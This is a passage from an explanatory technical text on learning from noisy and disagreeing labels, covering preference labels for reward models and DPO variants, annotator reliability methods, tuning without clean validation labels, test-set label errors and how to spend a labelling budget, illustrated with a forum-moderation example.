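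They also warn against giving less weight to heads that often disagree with the majority. That might improve the match with majority labels, but it could leave dissenters with less influence than in an ordinary vote. If the owners want some annotators to count more, they should decide whose judgement matters for the comment and write that down as they would any other rule.

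## Noisy preference labels in language-model training

Suppose the forum's owners also want a chatbot that answers members' questions about the rules. A question like "Can I quote an insult somebody sent me?" has no single correct answer, so the owners show annotators two answers from a language model and ask which is better. Each choice is a preference label, and slips and private rules affect these labels too.

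### From choices to rewards

The usual way to learn from such choices is to train a reward model, a network that reads a question and an answer and outputs a score, called the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts the difference into a probability, as in GLAD

Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is 2 higher wins 88% of the time, and one whose reward is 4 higher wins 98%. Training minimises −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the cross-entropy loss for the annotator's choice. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards.

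Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It defines the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(A) = β ln(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability the chatbot now gives answer A, π₀(A) is the probability it gave A before this training, and β is a setting. A label that favours A therefore directly raises A's probability relative to B's.

### How flips shrink rewards

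Suppose an annotator prefers A with probability p but records the opposite choice with probability e. The label then favours A with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With 10% flips, a preference of 88% becomes 80%. A reward model that fits those labels learns a smaller difference between the answers:

| True reward difference | Preference without flips | With 10% flips | Learned difference |
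|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 2.05 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% | 2.19 |

The better answer still gets the higher reward as long as e is below one half. But large reward differences shrink the most, and no difference can exceed 2.20, so a terrible answer gets almost the same penalty as a bad one. With DPO, the chatbot also shifts less towards the better answer.

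The learned differences also aren't additive. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, each difference shrinks to 1.42, but the difference between A and C shrinks to 2.05 instead of 2.83. No set of rewards fits all three comparisons, so the reward model can only approximate them, however many labels it gets.

### Brevity against detail

Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer detailed ones, and each picks their preferred kind 88% of the time. Short answers then win half of all comparisons, so the reward model learns that length doesn't matter, even though every annotator has a strong preference about it.

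A weak preference that both groups share can then decide the outcome. Suppose everyone slightly likes bullet points, which are worth 0.2 on the reward scale, compared with 2 for the right length. A detailed answer with bullet points beats a short plain one 90% of the time in one group and 14% in the other, or 52% overall. A short answer with bullet points also beats a detailed plain one 52% of the time overall. Bullet points therefore earn the higher reward whatever the answer's length, and the chatbot learns to use them everywhere. If all the annotators preferred short answers, a short plain answer would beat a detailed one with bullet points 86% of the time.

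Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report this kind of failure in their own reward models. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format. They give no figures and call the effect under-studied, so their finding supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much damage it does. Writing down beforehand what a good answer to each question should look like helped them avoid conflicting preferences.

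### What better instructions achieved

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve results. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

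They also tested how much help annotators need. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs, each time with more support, and the team trained a reward model on each result.

| What annotators received | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new annotation (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and criteria for judging it | 72.1 |
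| Also a full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another, so the first gain may not be real. The last gain is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it combines the effects of stricter rules and tools for looking up facts, which the experiment can't separate.

The project also avoided many clashes by having annotators work first on pairs that a language model had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discard pairs they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

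Reversing the labels on some of the discarded pairs and adding them to the training data raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels were apparently wrong by the benchmarks' standards, although nobody checked the reversed pairs thoroughly by hand.

### Whose idea of "helpful"

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts two influential projects from 2022. Anthropic wanted a helpful and harmless assistant, and wrote that it mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". It banned a few people for very poor work but did not select annotators for agreement. OpenAI selected annotators for agreement when it trained InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. Its researchers compared applicants' judgements with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, and answered questions about edge cases in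 a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

Anthropic's approach was closer to descriptive annotation and OpenAI's to prescriptive, but neither company followed its approach consistently. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack, which would have spread the researchers' views. In some of its instructions, OpenAI asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whether annotators should judge by company policy, the public's standards or their own. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like these may partly explain why agreement is often low in preference data.

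Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate qualities and choosing suitable annotators and rules for each. The forum could have its moderators judge whether an answer states the rules correctly, and ask members whether it is clear. The owners could decide how long answers should be, so that the preferred length no longer depends on who happened to label the most pairs.

### Answers without a settled preference

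Some annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with ratings from 0 to 100, one annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

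The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. The classification depends partly on their view of which exchanges anyone could have a preference about. The ratings are also weaker evidence about choices between two answers, because a person who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still pick the same answer every time.

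In PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so inconsistency was not evenly balanced noise. Part of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates everything near 100 will always look consistent. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

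An annotator who has no preference but must choose may in effect toss a coin. The resulting labels can look exactly like slips, or like a disagreement about criteria. In each of these cases, a person who prefers one kind of answer picks it 88% of the time, apart from slips:

| Situation | Share of labels for the short answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone prefers short answers, and 20% of labels are slips | 73% |
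| 80% of annotators prefer short answers and 20% prefer detailed ones | 73% |
| Everyone prefers short answers, but 40% of choices are coin tosses | 73% |

Correcting for a 20% flip rate turns 73% back into 88% in all three cases. In the second case, the correction treats a fifth of the annotators as if they had pressed the wrong button. A repeat check could distinguish the second case from the other two.

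### Conservative and robust DPO

Two variants of DPO correct for a flip rate that the developer supplies. Write d for the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Conservative DPO treats every label as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − e) ln σ(d) − e ln σ(−d)

With e at 10%, the loss on a single comparison is lowest at d = 2.20, so training doesn't push the chatbot to become ever more certain about one label. But the loss adds uncertainty to labels that the flips have already made less certain, rather than undoing the flips. A true difference of 2 therefore shrinks to 1.07, compared with 1.42 under ordinary DPO.

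Robust DPO applies the backward correction from the section on single noisy labels:

loss = [−(1 − e) ln σ(d) + e ln σ(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

With enough data and the right flip rate, this restores the difference of 2. It has the usual drawbacks of backward correction, which are higher variance and a loss with no lower limit.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared these variants with two newer methods. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. A Skywork reward model compared each fine-tuned model's answers with those of one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that each model won.

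| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction at all, which is consistent with the extra shrinkage. Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even though it was given the true flip rate, which people wouldn't know in a real project.

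### A weight for each comparison

RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives every comparison its own reliability weight w. If the model currently gives the reported choice a probability of p, the method assumes that

P(reported choice) = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 makes the comparison uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. Giving every comparison a weight of 1 − e would reproduce the flip formula. If each weight could vary freely, training could discount or reverse any label that conflicted with the model's predictions, so a penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the conflict is strong. Training alternates between updating the comparison weights and the chatbot. PLC-DPO, also from 2026, instead estimates how likely each label is to be correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the losses for those possibilities.

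Having only one label per comparison limits what any such method can recover. Suppose people prefer A to B 88% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped. A label favouring B could be a flip, or it could come from someone who really preferred B. The probability that it is a flip is 0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12), or about 45%. Even someone who knew the 88% rate exactly would be right slightly more often by trusting the label than by treating it as a flip.

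Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test misclassifies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is now the true reward difference. Identifying every flip among n comparisons requires reward differences of about ln n. For 20,000 comparisons that is 9.9, so people would have to choose the better answer 99.995% of the time. When a fixed share of the pairs have reward differences below a fixed margin, no method can find all the flips, and collecting more pairs doesn't help.

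In simulations where only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct ones. When any comparison could have a flipped label, RW-DPO mostly corrected the size of the rewards. Its overall error was 0.38, compared with 0.63 for ordinary DPO, but its error in the direction of the preference (the relative importance of different features) was 0.378, close to DPO's 0.383. With correct labels, the direction error was 0.150. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers, as they might if an annotator followed a private rule, the direction error was 0.566 for RW-DPO, 0.591 for DPO and 0.153 with correct labels.

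The language-model results don't show that finding flipped labels helped. Both new methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over correct and flipped labels, yet won as often as RW-DPO, which concentrated its corrections more on flipped ones. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Some of the gain presumably comes from training less hard on comparisons that are difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are wrong.

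### Annotator reliability in preference data

When several people have judged each pair, a project can estimate how reliable each person is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that ordinary training treats a 3 to 2 vote the same as a unanimous one. Their method, RGPO, first applies Dawid and Skene's model with three classes: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. It drops the pairs classed as ties. Each annotator's reliability is the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix.

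RGPO then gives each remaining pair a weight based on how strongly the reliable annotators agree. It adds up the reliabilities on each side and converts the shares P and 1 − P into a consistency score:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

The score s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The DPO loss for the pair is multiplied by (tanh(s/λ) + 1)/2, where λ is a hyperparameter. When λ is 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3 to 2 vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51, so contested pairs still have considerable influence.

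Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on real disagreement in MultiPref and part of the HelpSteer2 dataset. They added it to DPO and two related methods, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Of the 36 benchmark scores, 32 rose and four fell, and 15 of the rises were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, a variant of DPO that had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without the correction. With DPO on MultiPref, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

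Removing the reliability estimates cut that figure to 35.8%, while removing the weights cut it only to 37.5%. But the estimates also raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, so some of the benefit may come from discarding more contested pairs from the training data. Dropping the pairs that annotators felt least confident about helped less, giving 36.1%.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator. They found differences between the positions, but if a position contains labels from several people, its estimated reliability doesn't describe any one annotator. The scores still improved, which suggests that RGPO can help without measuring individual reliability accurately.

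Like Dawid and Skene's model, RGPO assumes that each item has one true label. If most of the forum's annotators liked short answers, RGPO could rate those who preferred detailed ones as unreliable and reduce their influence.

### From artificial flips to real disagreement

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program based on confident learning, on five datasets. The results seem to show how noisy real preference data is. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, the data from Anthropic's 2022 project, and 48% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 1% to 6% of the other three.

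The 39% is the share of labels that one detector flagged as suspicious, not a measured error rate. Anthropic's workers were free to apply their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmless", so many of the flagged labels may reflect sincere disagreement. The detector also seems to have scored each answer separately, since it processed 321,600 samples and HH-RLHF has about half that many training pairs. An annotator can rightly reject a good answer because the other one was better, but that label would look like a mistake without the other answer for comparison.

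Pan and colleagues tested their own method, SelectiveRM, on the three datasets with few flags. The method leaves out labels that don't fit the reward model's predictions for similar answers. With 20% of the labels flipped, it cut the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on the first HelpSteer dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Pan and colleagues argue that real preference noise depends on the particular answers, but they describe the flips in their tests only by giving separate rates for positive and negative labels. They also warn that the method may work less well when errors follow a systematic pattern.

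Gains under artificial flips are therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform when annotators disagree over what makes an answer good. In these tests the original label is correct by definition, and the flips follow no criterion that a model could learn. The tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are closer to the forum's situation, and they mostly showed small improvements over ordinary DPO. The benchmarks also use a language model as the judge, so a higher score means that the chatbot moved closer to that model's preferences, whether or not the method found the right balance between annotators who wanted brevity and those who wanted detail.

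## Choosing a method and testing it without clean labels

Almost every method so far has settings to choose, such as the strength of the trace penalty or the number of passes through the data. People usually train a model with each candidate setting and keep the one that scores best on validation data, which are labelled items held back from training. But the forum's validation labels also come from Anna, Ben and Carol, so they contain the same mistakes the method is supposed to correct.

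### When noisy validation labels pick the right model

Suppose annotators flip 20% of the validation labels at random. A model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so a model with a true accuracy of a scores

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

Measured against the noisy labels, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the two models disagree on 15% of comments, you need about 160 clean labels or 450 noisy ones to have a 95% chance of picking the better model.

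*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 proof that validation accuracy stays reliable when label errors depend only on the true class and the right label is the most likely one. Two models of similar quality can still be ranked in the wrong order if the label error rates differ between classes. Suppose 10% of comments violate the rules. One model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2.8% of allowed comments, while a more cautious one catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%. Their true accuracies are 96.5% and 96.1%. Measured against Carol's labels, they score 90.6% and 90.9%, because Carol misses a fifth of violations and the first model is marked wrong whenever it catches one of those.

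A habit that all the annotators share does more damage. Suppose the owners allow quoted insults, which make up 5% of comments, but every annotator follows Anna's rule and misapplies it 10% of the time. Measured against these annotators' labels, a model that applies the owners' rule perfectly scores 86%, and a model that copies Anna's rule scores 90%. A larger validation set labeled the same way would make us more likely to choose the model that copies Anna's rule.

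Herde and colleagues describe a partial remedy from 2017 that adds artificial errors to the training labels but not to the validation labels. This penalises models that readily fit spurious patterns. The artificial errors have to be based on an estimate of the real ones, though, so the forum would already need to know about the problem with quoted insults.

### How tuning changes the ranking

Herde and colleagues list 15 earlier studies that compared methods for learning from crowds, none of which systematically tuned the methods on noisy labels. Their own benchmark covers 13 methods. Two merge each item's labels before training, by majority vote or with Dawid and Skene's model, and the other 11 train on the raw labels. They used data from five real labelling projects, on music genres, outdoor scenes, similar-looking animals, news articles and film reviews. They made seven versions of each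 dataset, 35 in all, by keeping all the labels, a random selection or the worst ones.

For each method they tried 50 combinations of settings. They trained each combination on four fifths of the data and scored it on the rest, five times over, using these criteria:

| Criterion | Comparison on the held-out items |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The classifier's answer against the majority label |
| Weighted vote (two versions) | The classifier's answer against a vote that gives accurate annotators more weight |
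| Individual labels (two versions) | The label predicted for each annotator against the label that annotator gave |
| Ensemble | The average of a combination's ranks on the other criteria |

Choosing settings with true validation labels worked best overall, but the ensemble came close. The plain majority vote did worse than the ensemble but still clearly beat default settings. The defaults did badly even when the researchers had used true labels to tune them for each dataset, because they had tuned them for an ordinary classifier rather than for the method being tested.

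Tuning also changed which method performed best. On the full set of labels for the Reuters news articles, the crowd layer fell from first place with default settings to fifth after tuning with clean validation labels, while MaDL, an earlier method from Herde's group, rose from ninth to first. Across all the datasets, Tanno and colleagues' trace penalty did poorly with default settings and much better with settings chosen using the ensemble or true labels. If researchers tune their own method but run its competitors with default settings, the resulting ranking can therefore be misleading.

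Training on majority labels ranked last under every criterion. Three methods did consistently well: Ibrahim and colleagues' penalty that spreads out the classifier's outputs; COINNet, a related method that allows for unusual items; and Annot-Mix, which trains on blends of items and annotators. Annot-Mix also comes from Herde's group, so confirmation from another group would be useful.

These rankings don't show how large the differences were. They also average over very different conditions, since the share of wrong majority labels ranged from 11% to 87% and three of the seven versions of each dataset were deliberately built to keep wrong labels. A project with fairly accurate labels may gain much less.

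For projects without clean validation labels, Herde and colleagues recommend the majority-vote criterion or the ensemble. They also ask developers to state which settings matter and what range to search. They want methods tested on real crowd labels, with simulated labels only as a supplement. The ensemble can cancel out errors that differ between criteria, but not a bias that all the annotators share, because every criterion uses their labels.

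### Training methods compared

Wullschleger and colleagues also trained classifiers on the six datasets they had used to compare ways of combining labels. Besides the established methods, they tested two uses of item response models. One builds the model into the training loss to describe annotators' errors. The other trains on easy items first and adds harder ones as the classifier improves. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs. The scores for the easy-first method are for its simplest version. The last row is an "oracle", presumably trained on the true labels.

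| Training labels or method | Dopanim | Music | Film reviews | RTE | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 79.8 | 63.5 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Vote shares | 79.0 | 66.3 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| Dawid-Skene | 81.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 68.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| Crowd layer | 70.8 | 64.9 | 70.5 | 68.7 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| CoNAL | 80.5 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
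| Annot-Mix | 81.4 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Easy items first | 81.6 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| Oracle | 90.9 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 88.9 | 93.3 |

Annot-Mix had the best F1 score overall, which is consistent with its good results in *crowd-hpo*, although both studies used software from Herde's group. On the film reviews and RTE, the oracle did about as well as training on majority labels. Label errors apparently did not limit the classifiers there, so those two datasets are little help in judging which correction is best. On CIFAR-10H, simple vote shares beat the oracle by two points, probably because the shares, based on about 51 labels per picture, showed which classes look alike.

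Methods with better F1 scores often had worse calibration. On the film reviews, Annot-Mix raised F1 by 2.6 points over majority labels, but the average gap between its probabilities and how often it was right grew from 4.2 to 8.0 points. No method significantly beat majority labels on both F1 and calibration. The simplest easy-first method improved both on average, but the calibration improvement could have been due to chance.

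To test memorisation, the researchers gave false labels to 10% of the training items in the music and RTE datasets. They shifted every annotator's label on an item in the same way, so a majority that had been right now agreed on a wrong answer. Compared with training on majority labels, only the simplest easy-first method both fitted the false labels less and predicted the clean test set better, and the improvement on the test set was not significant. The researchers chose the items at random, so the test gives little evidence of whether a method can resist errors that come from a rule annotators share.

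Wullschleger and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the methods and warn that tuning might change the results. The crowd layer's low scores in particular may be due to poor settings, since its results varied widely between runs on some datasets.

### Errors in the test labels

Both comparisons relied on test labels that the researchers treated as correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites Northcutt and colleagues (2021) for the finding that errors in test sets are common and can change which model looks best. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found many more such errors.

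Test sets made of difficult items are especially likely to contain wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and a good model answers 90% of the correctly labelled items correctly. The model is marked wrong on 9.5% of all items because of its own mistakes and on nearly 5% because the labels are wrong. In a "hard" test set built from these failures, about a third of the labels will be wrong.

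*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used automated judges to check the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures. Accepting the judges' corrections as well as the original labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. Accepting extra answers can only raise a score, so adding any labels, even wrong ones, might have produced some of that gain. But for the five best models, between 31% and 37% of errors were on pictures the judges flagged as mislabelled.

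*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the assessment in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage, which is encouraging, but seven cases is a very small sample. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing flagged tasks changed the public rankings on five benchmarks.

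Wrong labels can also help detect a model that has been fitted to a benchmark's test data. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged suspicious items, and 81% of them were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items. One reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. According to the paper, this is consistent with training on the test data or tuning too closely to it.

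Audits of subjective labels depend heavily on the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. One language model confirmed 191 of them as errors, but a majority of three models confirmed only 118. Some of those 118 may still be sincere disagreements rather than errors.

A project that corrects its test set must avoid favouring the models it will test. The annotators who corrected two logic datasets for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) did not see the answers of the models being tested. The forum's moderators should likewise label comments without seeing the models' predictions or the annotators' labels, then discuss the comments they disagree on.

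They should also check comments where the model and the label agree. If the model and the annotators all follow Anna's rule, they will mislabel quoted insults in the same way, and rechecking only the mismatches would find none of those errors.

### Scores by level of agreement

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) shows that a single score can hide a much higher error rate on items that annotators disagree about. The dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not. Two fine-tuned Arabic models and GPT-5.6 Terra, a general language model, were wrong on 30% to 45% of the comments the annotators disagreed on and 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones.

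The majority label is an unreliable standard for comments that divide annotators. If two thirds of a population would call a comment sexist, a majority of three randomly chosen people will label it not sexist 26% of the time. A model's errors on unanimously labelled comments are therefore better evidence of a fault in the model, provided the annotators don't share a misreading.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 on the combined test set and the better Arabic model scored 0.77. However, false alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors across the test sets, compared with 42% to 58% for the Arabic models. Many of these false alarms were on religious advice about modesty. In one group of 35 such comments, all three annotators had labelled 23 as not sexist. For a platform that deletes comments automatically, the difference in false alarms would matter more than the three-point gap in scores.

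Training the Arabic models on vote shares mostly brought their predictions closer to the annotators' votes on divided comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. No model reliably identified which comments were divided, so the forum should separately test any model it wants to use to find them.

### Spending a budget for test labels

Collecting one label per item is usually the best way to find the better of two models. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Don't Label Twice* for two-class problems with a large enough budget, and a search over more than four billion combinations of values suggests it also holds for small budgets.

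If each label is right with probability q, the expected gap between the models' scores is 2q − 1 times the true gap. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, that factor is 0.60 for single labels and 0.79 for a majority of three, an increase of 32%. But spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items makes the comparison more precise by a factor of √3, or 73%. In the earlier example of models with accuracies of 90% and 85%, 600 single labels identify the better model about 97% of the time, and 200 majority labels about 93%.

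The result can fail when extra items are expensive, or when label errors favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt also define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole crowd would give. If most of the crowd follows Anna's rule, her rule is correct by that definition, even if the owners want a different one.

Single labels give the wrong figure for accuracy itself, 74% instead of 90% in the first example, and the forum can correct it only if it knows the labels' error rate. Surveys of opinion need far more people per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters carrying their habits from one item to the next. On one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for DICES, the chatbot safety dataset.

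A moderator's labels are most useful on the comments where two models disagree, because labels on the others can't change which model is more accurate. Suppose the models disagree on 90 of 600 comments. After the moderator has labeled 70 of those, one model has been right 46 times and the other 24. The moderator can stop there, because the second model would still be behind even if it were right on all 20 remaining comments.

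This shortcut saves fewer labels if the forum wants to know which model's confidence scores better identify its doubtful predictions. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) compared ways of scoring image classifiers' confidence and needed between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels to identify the best scoring method with certainty.

### From the available data to a first method

Before choosing a method, the forum should have a moderator label a small expert set. With 200 random comments, it can measure an accuracy of 90% to within about four points. Only about ten of those comments would be quoted insults, so the forum should add 50 more quoted insults and report the results on them separately. If the annotators mislabeled most of them, the forum has to correct the guidelines and relabel the quoted insults before comparing any methods.

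The forum can then use half of the expert set, alongside the noisy validation labels, to choose settings, and should save the other half for a single final test. A project with no expert set can use the ensemble criterion but can't check for a shared misreading.

| Available labels | First method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One per item, annotators unknown | Fine-tune a pretrained model, then have a person recheck the labels that confident learning flags | Ordinary training on all the labels |
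| One per item, annotators known | Estimate one confusion matrix per annotator during training | Ordinary training on all the labels |
| Several per item, annotators unknown | Train on vote shares | Majority labels |
| Several per item, annotators known | Annot-Mix, or Dawid and Skene's labels if calibration matters more | Majority labels and vote shares |
| Dozens per item | Train on vote shares | Majority labels |
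| Opinions, with many labels from each annotator | Predict each annotator separately | Vote shares |

When items have dozens of labels each, the theoretical analysis by Wei and colleagues also tends to support merging them. The choice of Annot-Mix is more tentative because it rests on two studies that share software. Whichever method is tried first, the baseline should get the same amount of tuning.

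The forum should keep the baseline unless the new method beats it by more than the usual variation between training runs, and does no worse on the quoted insults in the expert set. If a few rounds of tuning fail to produce such a gain, any improvement from further rounds will mostly be due to chance.

To decide whether to buy more labels, the forum can train one model on half of its labels and another on all of them. If doubling the data barely improved the score, doubling it again probably won't be worth the money. New labels should usually go to new comments. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in three datasets of emotions in conversation, a second extra label on an item improved predictions of the annotators' votes only about a third as much as the first.
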